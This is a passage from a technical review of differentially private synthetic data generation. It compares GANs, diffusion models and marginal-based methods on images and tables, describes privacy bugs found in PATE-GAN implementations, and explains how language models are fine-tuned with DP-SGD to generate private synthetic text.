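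In the first two rows, plain DPGAN beats GS-WGAN on every dataset, which supports Bie and colleagues' ranking, this time with both GANs tested in the same laboratory. But DPGAN fails on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, where its output shows mode collapse. About two thirds of its images lie close to some real photograph, the highest share for any method in the benchmark, but only 1% of the real photographs have a generated image close to them.

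The largest gain on CIFAR-10 comes from public data. PDP-Diffusion adds one step to DPDM, pretraining on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs. This raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.8% to 70.1% but does not improve it on MNIST, presumably because a model learns little about handwritten digits from photographs. PrivImage takes a noisy count of what the private images show and pretrains only on the public images that match. DP-LoRA uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and trains small matrices added to it. On Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, DP-LoRA's images were almost as useful as the real ones.

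Pretraining on public data isn't always needed. DP-FETA, a diffusion model that uses no public data, got the best scores on the two simplest datasets, 98.1% on MNIST and 87.3% on Fashion-MNIST. It starts by learning from noisy average images of the private data.

At tighter budgets, diffusion models lose some of their lead. At ε = 1, DPGAN beat the un-pretrained DPDM on MNIST (92.4% against 89.2%), CelebA and Camelyon. At ε = 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST, the two best methods were DP-Kernel (71.2%) and DP-MERF (70.6%), neither of which uses DP-SGD. DP-MERF condenses the whole dataset into a list of averages, adds noise to the list and trains a generator to match it. The list needs far less noise than thousands of gradients with millions of coordinates each, but it captures less detail. Both methods fell behind as ε grew.

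None of the methods that rely on DP-SGD handled larger images well. When Gong and colleagues raised the resolution of the faces from 32×32 to 128×128, DPGAN's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 39.9% and PrivImage's from 92.0% to 61.2%. Another pretrained diffusion model had the best score at the higher resolution, 83.6%. All the generators had only about 3.8 million parameters, and Gong and colleagues expect that larger ones might do better.

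### Noisy counts beat GANs on tables

A few well-chosen statistics can capture much of what an analyst needs from a table. A marginal is a table of counts for one or more columns, such as the number of people at each combination of education level and income band. A marginal-based method adds noise to some marginals and builds a synthetic table to match them.

The noise does little harm because one person changes only one cell of each marginal, by one. Adult, a common test set drawn from census records, has 32,561 rows, and one of its columns gives each person's relationship to others in the household as one of six values. The average cell of that column's marginal holds about 5,400 people, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 would change its count by about 0.2%.

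Tao, McKenna and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation Algorithms*, compared marginal-based methods with GANs and other approaches. They selected twelve methods, including four GANs (DPGAN, PATE-GAN, DP-CTGAN and PATE-CTGAN), and used seven datasets at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10, but one non-GAN method never produced usable output. As a baseline, they added a simple program that measures each column separately with noise and then fills every column at random, ignoring relationships between columns.

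Some of the GANs could not reproduce the distribution of even a single column. At ε = 1, the overlap between the real and synthetic age distributions in Adult was 96% for MST, a marginal-based method, and 94% for the baseline. It was 87% for PATE-CTGAN, 76% for DP-CTGAN, 39% for DPGAN and 30% for PATE-GAN.

The private GANs did no better at preserving relationships between columns. Tao and colleagues sorted every pair of columns into one of four levels of correlation, from low to strong, and checked how often the synthetic table gave the same level as the real one. On the categorical columns of Adult, MST matched 75% of the pairs. The baseline, which treats all columns as unrelated, matched 44%. PATE-CTGAN and DP-CTGAN also matched 44%, because their columns were nearly independent. DPGAN matched 33% and PATE-GAN 25%, worse than the baseline because they introduced correlations that the real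 data do not have.

Classifiers trained on the GANs' tables were generally no more accurate than one that always predicts the most common label. A classifier trained on the best marginal-based table for the Adult dataset had an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for one trained on the real data. F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. MST, a marginal-based method, had an average rank of 1.56 across all datasets, measures and values of ε.

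Tao and colleagues may have put the GANs at a disadvantage by running them with default settings, and Bie and colleagues' results on images show how much that can hurt performance. The choice of tables may also have worked against the GANs, since six of the seven had fewer than 25 columns. Ganev and colleagues cite three other benchmarks in which PATE-GAN was among the best methods for training classifiers, especially on tables with many columns. However, those benchmarks used versions of the PATE-GAN code that leak more information than their stated ε allows, so part of PATE-GAN's advantage may come from weaker privacy.

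### How AIM chooses what to count

MST measures pairs of columns that together link the whole table in a tree. AIM, published a year later by several of the same researchers, decides what to measure as it goes along:

1. Measure every single column with noise, and fit a graphical model, a compact description of how the columns depend on each other.
2. Compare the model's predictions with the real counts for many small groups of columns.
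3. Choose a group that the model predicts badly, and measure its marginal with noise.
4. Refit the model and return to step 2 until the privacy budget runs out.
5. Sample synthetic rows from the final model.

Steps 2 and 3 use the private data, so AIM must choose a group at random rather than take the one with the largest error. It gives groups with large errors much better odds and deducts the privacy loss of the choice from the budget.

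The score that determines these odds includes a penalty for the noise. If a marginal has n cells and the noise on each has a standard deviation of σ, the expected total error from measuring it is

nσ√(2/π).

With σ = 10, two columns with ten values each give 100 cells and an expected error of about 800 people. Measuring the pair is worthwhile if the model's current prediction is off by more than that. Two columns with a hundred values each give 10,000 cells and an expected error of about 80,000, more than twice the number of people in Adult, so measuring them would add more error than it could remove.

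The graphical model estimates the relationships AIM has not measured. Suppose AIM has measured age with education, and education with income. The model can then draw an age and an education level from the first marginal, and an income from the second, given the education level. This assumes that income doesn't depend on age among people with the same education. If older graduates earn more than younger ones, the comparison in step 2 will show an error for age and income, and AIM is likely to measure that pair next. A method that chooses all its marginals at the start can't use this feedback.

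### The 2025 benchmark

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, tested AIM and seven other methods on five tables with between 37,881 and 134,658 rows. Two tables come from US census data, and the others hold a Portuguese bank's marketing records, simulated particle collisions and a lender's loan records. ε was 0.2, 1 or 5. They left out DPGAN, PATE-GAN and similar designs because these had performed poorly in earlier work, so the benchmark doesn't show how those GANs compare with AIM on these tables. They did include three other neural methods. GEM trains a neural generator to match noisy marginals, which it selects in rounds much as AIM does. DP-MERF matches noisy averages, as it does with images, and TabDDPM is a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD. The table gives the average F1 score of four kinds of classifier at ε = 1.

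| Method | Census, income | Census, employment | Bank | Particle collisions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| PrivMRF, also marginal-based | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| GEM | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| DP-MERF | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| TabDDPM | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Real data | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

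AIM loses 0.01 or 0.02 on three of the tables and at most 0.08 on the others. Even at ε = 0.2, it scores 0.76 on the income data.

Diffusion models, which did best on images, came last or nearly last on tables. Chen, Li and colleagues found that TabDDPM's training error did not settle under DP-SGD. They suspect that errors do more damage to tables than to images, because a table's usefulness depends on exact values and on the overall distribution of the rows. TabDDPM was also not pretrained on public data, and such pretraining had accounted for most of the diffusion models' success on CIFAR-10.

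The best methods can be slow. Marginal-based methods need numerical columns cut into bins. On the particle data, AIM took 18 minutes with 100 equal bins per column. With bins adapted to the data, it had fewer values per column, used its budget on more marginals and took 690 minutes. GEM took six minutes or less, partly because it ran on graphics processors. Marginals also require a fixed list of columns, each with a manageable number of possible values, which free-text notes lack.

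### A partial return of the GAN

Two papers from November 2025, *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* and *PrAda-GAN*, return to neural networks for private tables. *PrAda-GAN* combines a GAN with a Bayesian network, a map of which columns depend directly on which others.

*PrAda-GAN* compares its method with others, including AIM, PrivMRF, GEM and DP-MERF, on three tables with five types of prediction model. At ε = 0.2, PrAda-GAN had the lowest error in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons. With one common type of model, its error was 0.83 against AIM's 0.99 on California house prices, 0.96 against 1.06 on a second housing table, and 0.94 against 1.01 on records of computer activity. Its error on the California data fell to 0.71 at ε = 1 and 0.62 at ε = 5.

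So a GAN can beat the marginal-based methods on some tables at a strict privacy budget, at least when it is given information about the structure of the columns. All three tables consist of numbers, which AIM has to bin. The GAN may not have the same lead on tables of categories, such as census answers, which need no binning.

### Medical records

Medicine was among the first proposed uses of private GANs. In *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing*, Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied a form of DPGAN to data from SPRINT, a large trial of blood-pressure treatment. They wanted to spare researchers the formal collaborations and lengthy data agreements usually needed before sharing individual patients' records.

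One analysis they had in mind is propensity score matching, which pairs treated patients with untreated ones who were about equally likely to receive the treatment. It needs each patient's full record, because the likelihood of treatment depends on many characteristics. This is a demanding use for a private GAN, since the GANs that Tao and colleagues tested failed to preserve relationships between columns. Those tests used other data and later code, so the SPRINT records may not have the same fault, but the possibility is a reason to check any such analysis against the real trial first.

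### Could anyone reproduce PATE-GAN?

In the most thorough check of a private GAN, Ganev and colleagues repeated the PATE-GAN developers' experiments at ε = 1 with six public implementations, three of them by members of the original team. The experiments used four public datasets, which cover credit-card fraud, cervical cancer, spoken letters and epileptic seizures.

They followed the original procedure, which favours the method by taking the best score from 25 synthetic datasets for each of twelve classifiers. The score is the AUC, here the chance that the classifier ranks a positive case above a negative one. For credit-card fraud, the published figure was 0.874 and SmartNoise's version got 0.736. Chance is 0.5, so the margin above chance fell from 0.374 to 0.236, a loss of 37%. The table shows the average loss over the four datasets and some of the errors in each program.

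| Implementation | Average loss of AUC above chance | Errors that affect privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First release, 2019 | 25% | No teachers; no tally of the privacy loss |
| Updated release, 2021 | 51% | All teachers use the same part of the data; wrong noise scale |
| synthcity | 34% | Every teacher ends up using all the data; the tally is too low |
| Alan Turing Institute | 77% | No teachers; no tally of the privacy loss |
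| Borealis AI | 28% | The tally is wrong; column ranges come straight from the data |
| SmartNoise | 27% | The tally is wrong |

None of the six PATE-GAN programs matched the published results overall. The first release expects the user to supply the number of records with each label, and its developers had used the exact counts from the private data. Ganev and colleagues came close to the published results when they did the same. Without the counts, the program scored 0.500 on credit-card fraud, no better than chance, because it failed to learn the fraudulent class, which is only 0.17% of transactions. Supplying the counts raised that score to 0.876 and reduced the average shortfall over the four datasets from 25% to 3%. Much of the published performance therefore depended on private information that the stated ε did not cover. The results also contradict the claim that PATE-GAN always beats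 DPGAN, since the six programs beat DPGAN's published scores in only 13 of 24 comparisons.

Ganev and colleagues counted 19 privacy violations, many of them slips of a few characters. The first release used ^ for a power, but that symbol means something else in Python, so the program added too little noise. The updated release set the noise scale to λ, where PATE requires 1/λ. These experiments used λ = 0.001, so the scale was 0.001 instead of 1,000, a million times too small. In the Borealis AI and SmartNoise programs, a missing logarithm made the calculated privacy loss far too high. This error does not weaken the guarantee, but it stops training before the privacy budget is used up.

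Membership inference exposed leaks in all six programs, and these leaks did not depend on artificial records. One attack used only simple statistics of the synthetic columns, such as their averages and extremes, to target an unusual real record from the cervical cancer table.

The synthcity and SmartNoise libraries each had more than 4,500 downloads a month. In June 2024, Ganev and colleagues sent the faulty lines of code and possible corrections to the developers of all six programs. By February 2025, none of the errors had been fixed.

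## How is a language model turned into a generator of private text?

The methods described so far don't transfer easily to text. A GAN's generator learns from the effect of small changes to its output, but words can't be changed by small amounts, and marginal-based methods need a fixed list of columns. A language model already produces text, and its only training objective is to maximize the probability of the training documents, so training doesn't require balancing two networks.

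In 2019, Bommasani, Wu and Schofield proposed taking GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public web pages, fine-tuning it on private text with differential privacy and then sampling from it. Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) point out in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* that the proposal came without an implementation or a test. Yue and colleagues published a working version in 2022, using 1.9 million Yelp reviews.

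### The recipe

Suppose one of the private records is a five-star review of a bar, "Great tacos and cold beer".

1. **Add a conditioning prefix.** This is a short text that states the record's labels. Yue and colleagues put "Business Type: Bar | Review Stars: 5.0" in front of such a review. With ten types of business and five ratings, they had 50 different prefixes.
2. **Fine-tune a pretrained model with DP-SGD.** The model learns to continue each prefix with the review that belongs to it.
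3. **Choose the prefixes for the synthetic data.** If 8% of the real reviews are five-star reviews of bars, a synthetic set of 100,000 would use this prefix 8,000 times.
4. **Sample one token at a time.** Starting from the prefix, the computer draws one token after another from the model's probabilities, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The result might be "Friendly staff and a great happy hour", and its labels are already known from the prefix.

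The fine-tuning step works on the probability of a review x = (x₁, …, xₙ) given its prefix c, which the model builds up token by token:

P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c).

If each word of the bar review is one token, and the model gives the five words probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.3, 0.01 and 0.4, the whole review has a probability of 0.0000012. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of this number, about 13.6, and fine-tuning adjusts the model to lower this loss. DP-SGD clips the gradient of the whole review, not of each word, so the privacy guarantee covers the whole review.

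Most researchers use DP-Adam, a variant of DP-SGD. The Adam training method keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. DP-Adam calculates these averages from the clipped and noisy gradients, so the calculation is post-processing and adds nothing to the privacy loss.

The proportions in step 3 also come from the private data. Yue and colleagues used the exact proportions for simplicity, so their stated ε does not fully cover the finished dataset. The first PATE-GAN code took a similar shortcut. Adding noise to the 50 counts behind the proportions would close this gap. The counts average 38,000 reviews each, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 would change a typical count by about 0.03%. A data holder can also ignore the real proportions and generate equal numbers of every kind of review.

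### When the model ignores its prefix

If the model writes a complaint after "Review Stars: 5.0", the synthetic dataset gains a wrongly labelled record, and a classifier trained on it learns from the error. Kurakin and colleagues believe that private training makes such mismatches more likely because the ordinary loss covers every token in the training record, including the prefix. The model therefore also learns to predict that "Stars" follows "Review", which is unnecessary because the user always supplies the prefix. DP-SGD adds noise to the prefix's share of the gradient too, which makes the model respond less reliably to the prefix. Clipping probably makes this worse, because it caps the length of the record's total gradient and the prefix's share leaves less for the review.

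Mattern, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing*, add a penalty for text that would fit the wrong label. Their prefixes are plain instructions, such as "Write a good review about a book:", which let the model draw on what it learned in pretraining. Write NLL for the loss described above (the negative log-likelihood), i(a) for the instruction that matches the review's attributes a, and i(a) ⊕ x for that instruction followed by the review. The prompt-mismatch loss is

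L = NLL(i(a) ⊕ x) − (λ / |I_wrong|) · Σ NLL(i_w ⊕ x),

where the sum runs over all instructions i_w in the set of wrong ones, I_wrong, and λ is 0.2. Suppose the bar review has a loss of 13.6 after the right instruction and an average of 14.0 after the wrong ones. Then L is 13.6 − 0.2 × 14.0 = 10.8. If training makes the review less likely after the wrong instructions, so that their average loss rises to 16.0, L falls to 10.4.

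As written, the formula counts an instruction as wrong only if every attribute in it is wrong. For the bar review, that means 36 combinations of nine other businesses and four other ratings. This leaves out "bar, two stars", the kind of mistake that would matter most to someone training a star-rating classifier. Scoring the review 36 more times is also slow. When there are many labels, Mattern and colleagues suggest drawing a few wrong ones at random for each batch, or using only those most similar to the right one.

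Putta, Steele and Ferrara, whose work Kurakin and colleagues summarise, attach a small network called a discriminator to the language model. It predicts a text's label from the language model's internal representation of the text, and its error is part of the training loss. This trains the language model to represent positive and negative reviews differently. Unlike the discriminator in a GAN, it is not trained to distinguish real text from generated text.

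Kurakin and colleagues' own remedy is to leave the prefix out of the loss. Let z₁ to z_k be the tokens of the prefix and z_{k+1} to z_n those of the review. The general form of the loss is

L = −Σ wᵢ log P(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁),

with i running from 1 to n. Ordinary training sets every weight wᵢ to 1. The Prefix-LM loss, which researchers had already used for other language models, sets the weights of the prefix tokens to zero, which leaves

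L = −Σ log P(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), with i running from k + 1 to n.

The prefix still affects training, because the model conditions on it when predicting each word of the review. The method needs no additional network or extra passes over wrong labels, and it works for any number of labels.

In Kurakin and colleagues' own runs, the Prefix-LM loss usually did better than the ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues also beat the scores published by Putta's and Mattern's teams, but this is weaker evidence for the Prefix-LM loss, because their model had 8 billion parameters and Mattern and colleagues' had 1.5 billion. Yue and colleagues got useful reviews from prefixes without any of the three remedies, so the ordinary loss doesn't always fail.

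Dividing each record's loss by its number of tokens also helped. This puts long and short reviews on a similar scale, which makes it easier to choose a clipping limit. On Yelp reviews, Kurakin and colleagues needed a limit of about 2,000 without this step, and the fine-tuned model reached an accuracy of 0.29. With this step, they used a limit of 1 and accuracy was 0.43. The advantage mostly disappeared when they searched thoroughly for the best settings.

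### Training fewer weights

Full fine-tuning changes all 8 billion parameters of Kurakin and colleagues' model. LoRA freezes them, adds a small correction LR to each large weight matrix W, and trains only L and R. One of the model's layers could have a W with 4,096 rows and 32,768 columns, or 134 million weights. At rank 8, L is 4,096 by 8 and R is 8 by 32,768, so together they have about 295,000 weights. Over the whole model, LoRA trains about 20 million weights. Kurakin and colleagues got the best results with ranks between 8 and 32.

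Prompt tuning trains even fewer weights. It freezes the whole model and places a few trainable vectors before the embeddings of the text. The model processes these vectors like token embeddings, although they don't correspond to any token in its vocabulary. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so five vectors add 20,480 trainable weights and ten add about 41,000.

Prompt tuning usually starts from the embeddings of real words, but this worked badly under DP. Starting instead from random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic reviews from 72% to 88% at ε = 1. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that noise makes it hard for training to recover from a bad starting point.

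A common argument for training fewer weights concerns the noise. As Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, DP-SGD adds separate noise to each of the p trainable weights, and the length of the whole noise vector is about Cσ√p. With a clipping limit C and a noise multiplier σ of 1, this gives:

| Method | Trainable weights | Length of the noise |
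|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | 89,000 |
| LoRA | 20 million | 4,500 |
| Prompt tuning | 41,000 | 200 |

The clipped gradients of a batch of 1,024 reviews sum to a vector of length at most 1,024. The noise added in full fine-tuning is almost 90 times as long, and full fine-tuning did produce the least useful private text in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments.

But LoRA beat prompt tuning on all three of Kurakin and colleagues' datasets at every private setting, so the length of the noise can't be the whole explanation. If it were, prompt tuning would be the best of the three methods. They conclude that there is a "sweet spot" in the number of trained weights. Prompt tuning's 20,000 to 41,000 may be too few to capture what is particular to the private text.

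Other experiments contradict the argument more directly. Li and colleagues found that larger pretrained models did better under DP, even though the noise vector gets longer as models grow, and that methods with fewer trainable weights did not reliably beat full fine-tuning. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters). Full fine-tuning won eight of the nine comparisons, which covered three datasets at three values of ε. On PubMed, a collection of medical abstracts, a small model trained on synthetic text from the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 at ε = 4 predicted 37.7% of the next words correctly, compared with 34.7% when the text came from the LoRA version.

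The total length of the noise may be the wrong measure of its harm. DP-SGD spreads the noise evenly over all directions, so its standard deviation along any single direction is σC, whether there are 41,000 trainable weights or 8 billion. If most of the 1,024 gradients point in similar directions, their sum can be hundreds of units long in one direction, where the noise is about 1. Noise in the other directions does harm only if moving the weights that way changes the model's output, and the output of a well-pretrained model may change little.

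Some of the disagreement probably also comes from training settings. When Kurakin and colleagues cut the learning rate for full fine-tuning to a third of its best value, the later classifier's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 69.1%. When they roughly tripled it, training broke down. A poorly chosen learning rate can therefore reduce accuracy more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning does.

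LoRA still has the practical advantage of shorter training than full fine-tuning. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, full private fine-tuning took 20 to 80 hours, LoRA took three hours to two days, and prompt tuning took 1.5 to 20 hours.

### Large batches and ghost clipping

Developers usually fine-tune language models with small batches and a low learning rate, but these settings tend to fail under DP. Li and colleagues tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate on GPT-2 at ε = 3, with a fixed number of passes over the data, and got the best text with large batches and a high learning rate. They also found it best to set the clipping limit so low that almost every gradient gets clipped.

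Larger batches weaken privacy because each record takes part in more steps. To keep the same ε over a fixed number of steps, the trainer must raise σ. But σ grows more slowly than the batch size B, so the noise in the average gradient, which is proportional to σ/B, still shrinks. Larger batches also require more computation. When Kurakin and colleagues moved their prompt tuning from 220 steps with 1,024 reviews each to 880 steps with 4,096 each, they processed 16 times as many reviews, and the later classifier's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 88.1%.

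Memory runs out sooner because DP-SGD has to clip each review's gradient separately, and each gradient has one number for every trainable weight. At four bytes per number, a gradient for 8 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes, so a batch of 1,024 reviews would need about 33 terabytes. With LoRA's 20 million weights, a gradient takes up 80 megabytes. Kurakin and colleagues split each batch into chunks (32 reviews each for full fine-tuning and LoRA) and added up the clipped gradients from all the chunks before updating the model. This gives the same result as processing the whole batch at once, but takes longer.

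Li and colleagues found a way to clip gradients without storing them, which they named ghost clipping. Clipping requires only the length of each gradient. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the gradient for one token is a matrix formed from two vectors: the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The length of this matrix is the product of the two vectors' lengths. If those lengths are 2 and 2.5, the gradient has length 5, and the computer can find this without filling in the matrix's 134 million entries.

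A review with T tokens takes slightly more work, because its gradient is the sum of T such matrices. The computer makes a T × T table of the dot products between the input vectors and a second table of the dot products between the output gradients, then multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is the squared length of the layer's gradient. For a review of 128 tokens, each table has 16,384 entries.

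The length of a review's full gradient is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of its layer gradients. If that length is 5 and the clipping limit is 1, the computer multiplies the review's loss by 0.2. After doing this for every review, it computes one ordinary gradient for the whole batch, which equals the sum of the clipped gradients. Li and colleagues needed almost no more memory than for non-private training, but they had to run one extra backward pass through the network per batch.

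The tables grow with the square of the text's length, so a document of 10,000 tokens needs 100 million entries in each. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) estimate the gradient's length instead of calculating it. Multiplying a matrix by a vector of random signs gives a new vector whose squared length equals, on average, the squared length of the matrix. A few random vectors therefore give an estimate using much less memory. If the estimate is too low, a record can have more influence than the clipping limit allows, and the privacy analysis has to account for this. Ullah and colleagues prove that their method needs about as much noise as exact clipping. With Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, it matched the usual method on long texts for classification, question answering and summarising.

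### Choosing how to sample

Sampling doesn't use up any privacy budget, so the data holder can try different ways of drawing tokens from the finished model. The main setting is the temperature t. The model gives each possible token i a score uᵢ, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/t).

Suppose only two words can come next, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature t = 1. These become 94% and 6% at t = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at t = 2. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied and less repetitive, but also adds mistakes.

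A sampler can also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Yue and colleagues combined k = 50 with p = 0.9, and Mattern and colleagues used p = 0.8.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens. Temperatures below 1 never helped in their tests. On film reviews, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduced the accuracy of a pretrained classifier from 85.3% to 80.7%. Raising it to 1.2 improved the pretrained classifier's accuracy to 87.1%, but reduced that of a simpler classifier trained from scratch from 84.2% to 77.4%. Ponomareva and colleagues note that *MAUVE* reports better text with nucleus sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens. The two findings are compatible if the text readers consider good differs from the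 text a classifier needs. For example, rare words can make a review clumsier but still be useful for training a classifier.

### A small model that already follows instructions

Training a large model may be impossible if the data holder has little computing power or the private text has to stay on people's phones. For these cases, Tan and colleagues designed CTCL, which fine-tunes a generator with only 140 million parameters. DP noise badly degrades small models, so CTCL does as much of the training as possible on public text.

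The generator starts as BART-base, a public model. Tan and colleagues used another language model to describe public web documents, including their type and keywords, and collected 430 million pairs of a description and its document. They then trained BART to write each document from its description. This taught the generator to follow a prefix before it was trained on the private data.

They also sorted more than 6 million Wikipedia pages into 1,300 topics and gave each topic ten keywords. A data holder assigns every private document to the nearest topic, counts the documents in each topic, and adds noise to the counts. The data holder then fine-tunes the model with DP, using the ten keywords for each document's topic as the conditioning prefix. The bar review might get a prefix of words about beer and pubs, even though nobody had labelled it. To generate text, the data holder prompts the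 model with each topic's keywords in proportion to the topic's noisy count. The stated ε covers both the counts and the fine-tuning.

To test the parts separately, Tan and colleagues trained a small language model on the synthetic text and measured its perplexity on real text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A model that always split its probability equally among 50 tokens, one of them correct, would score 50.

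| Generator | Without noise | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 63.1 | 572.9 |
| with keywords | 49.3 | 291.6 |
| with keywords and practice on public pairs | 48.4 | 125.6 |

Keywords help in both columns. Practice on public data cuts perplexity by more than half with noise, but makes almost no difference without it. A generator that can already follow a prefix has less to learn from the private records, so DP-SGD degrades it less.

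On the PubMed abstracts at ε = 1, a small model trained on CTCL's text predicted 34.5% of next words correctly. The figure was 26.7% for plain private fine-tuning of BART and 36.8% for full fine-tuning of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Tan and colleagues treat the GPT-2 result as an upper bound, but to save computation they trained GPT-2 with batches of 256 documents, compared with 4,096 for CTCL. Private training benefits from large batches, so GPT-2 could probably have done better.

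### Resampling by private votes

Even a well-trained generator may produce too much of one kind of text and too little of another. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) corrected this imbalance after generation. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with LoRA and DP-Adam on 180,000 private requests that people had typed into chatbots, then sampled a million synthetic requests.

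A clustering program then sorted the synthetic requests into 1,000 groups, each containing requests with similar embeddings. Each real request counted as one vote for the group closest to it. Yu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each group's total and drew synthetic requests from the groups in proportion to the noisy totals. If a group received 360 of the 180,000 votes, they would keep about 360 of its requests in a new set of 180,000. The group with the most votes contained questions about programming in Python, while the groups with the fewest votes had no recognisable theme.

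The votes use private data but consume little of the privacy budget, because each real request changes one total by one and the totals are released only once. Voting raised the overall ε from 5.94 to 5.98. Groups receive 180 votes on average, so noise of 10 has a limited effect. More groups would describe the real requests in finer detail, but each would get fewer votes, so the noise would matter more. In tests with 100 to 2,000 groups, the benefit first grew with the number of groups and then levelled off or declined.

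Resampling raised the MAUVE score from 0.912 to 0.975. That gain is partly expected because MAUVE, like the resampling, sorts embeddings into clusters and compares the shares. In a more independent test, a chatbot was fine-tuned on the synthetic requests, with answers written by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 compared its replies with those of a baseline chatbot. Resampling raised its win rate from 62.7% to 67.8%. A chatbot trained on resampled requests generated at ε = 2.91 won 65.6% of comparisons, more than one trained on unfiltered requests generated at ε = 5.94.

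Tan and colleagues found much smaller gains from the method. On the PubMed abstracts, resampling the output of the smallest GPT-2 raised next-word accuracy from 35.0% to 35.3% at ε = 4, and from 26.8% to 27.6% at ε = 1. With BART at ε = 1, accuracy fell slightly. Voting can only select from the texts the generator has produced, and at that noise level a small model may not have generated enough good ones.

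## Can the synthetic text replace the real text, and what does it lose?

Most studies judge private synthetic text only by how well it trains a classifier. For broad categories, such as positive and negative reviews, a classifier trained on synthetic text does almost as well as one trained on real text, even at a strict ε. The losses are larger for fine-grained categories and unusual subjects, and largest for specific facts.

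### Early results on reviews and news

Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on 5,000 IMDb film reviews at ε = 3. They then used its synthetic reviews to train BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. BERT classified 89.1% of real test reviews correctly, compared with 90.9% when trained on the real reviews. Direct private training, which trains the classifier on the real reviews with DP, reached only 83.6%.

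Yue and colleagues had far more data (1.9 million Yelp reviews) and a harder task, since their classifier had to predict a rating from one to five stars. They generated 100,000 reviews at ε = 4. The classifier was 69.4% accurate when trained on reviews from their largest generator, compared with 73.3% when trained on real reviews.

Kurakin and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter generator and a stricter ε of 1. On AGNews, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, BERT reached 89.4% accuracy when trained on text from a LoRA-tuned generator, compared with 89.8% when trained privately on the real articles. With text from a fully fine-tuned generator, it reached only 65.7%. At ε = 3, the LoRA text gave 89.6%, while Putta's team had reported 86.7% with a much smaller generator.

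The table shows the main results as accuracy in per cent. Kurakin and colleagues' synthetic text comes from LoRA.

| Task | Real text | Synthetic, no DP | Synthetic, with DP | Direct private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattern and colleagues: IMDb sentiment, ε = 3 | 90.9 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 83.6 |
| Yue and colleagues: Yelp star rating, ε = 4 | 73.3 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| Yue and colleagues: Yelp business type, ε = 4 | 77.5 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 76.4 |
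| Kurakin and colleagues: IMDb sentiment, ε = 1 | 93.7 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 88.6 |
| Kurakin and colleagues: Yelp sentiment, ε = 1 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| Kurakin and colleagues: AGNews topic, ε = 1 | 93.7 | 91.8 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the three teams' methods, because the tasks, amounts of data and values of ε all differ. Ponomareva and colleagues add that most papers on private text do not discuss their privacy unit, and that comparing scores across different units is largely meaningless.

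Generating more synthetic text can raise the scores a little. When Kurakin and colleagues used prompt tuning at ε = 1 to generate six times as many IMDb reviews as there were real ones, BERT's accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.7%.

### Why synthetic text can beat direct private training

Synthetic text did better than direct private training in three of the table's six rows. In theory, direct training should do better, because generating text first is an indirect and harder way to train a private classifier. The generator has to learn whole reviews, while the classifier only has to learn what separates the labels.

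Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that the generator has already learned from an enormous collection of public text how people praise and criticise things, and its synthetic reviews pass some of this on to the classifier. If so, a classifier with no pretraining of its own should gain the most from synthetic text. They tested this with a small convolutional network (CNN) trained from scratch. On IMDb at ε = 1, the CNN scored 69.3% with direct private training and 87.6% with synthetic reviews. Pretrained BERT rose only from 88.6% to 90.0%. On AGNews, the CNN gained 5.9 points and BERT lost 0.4.

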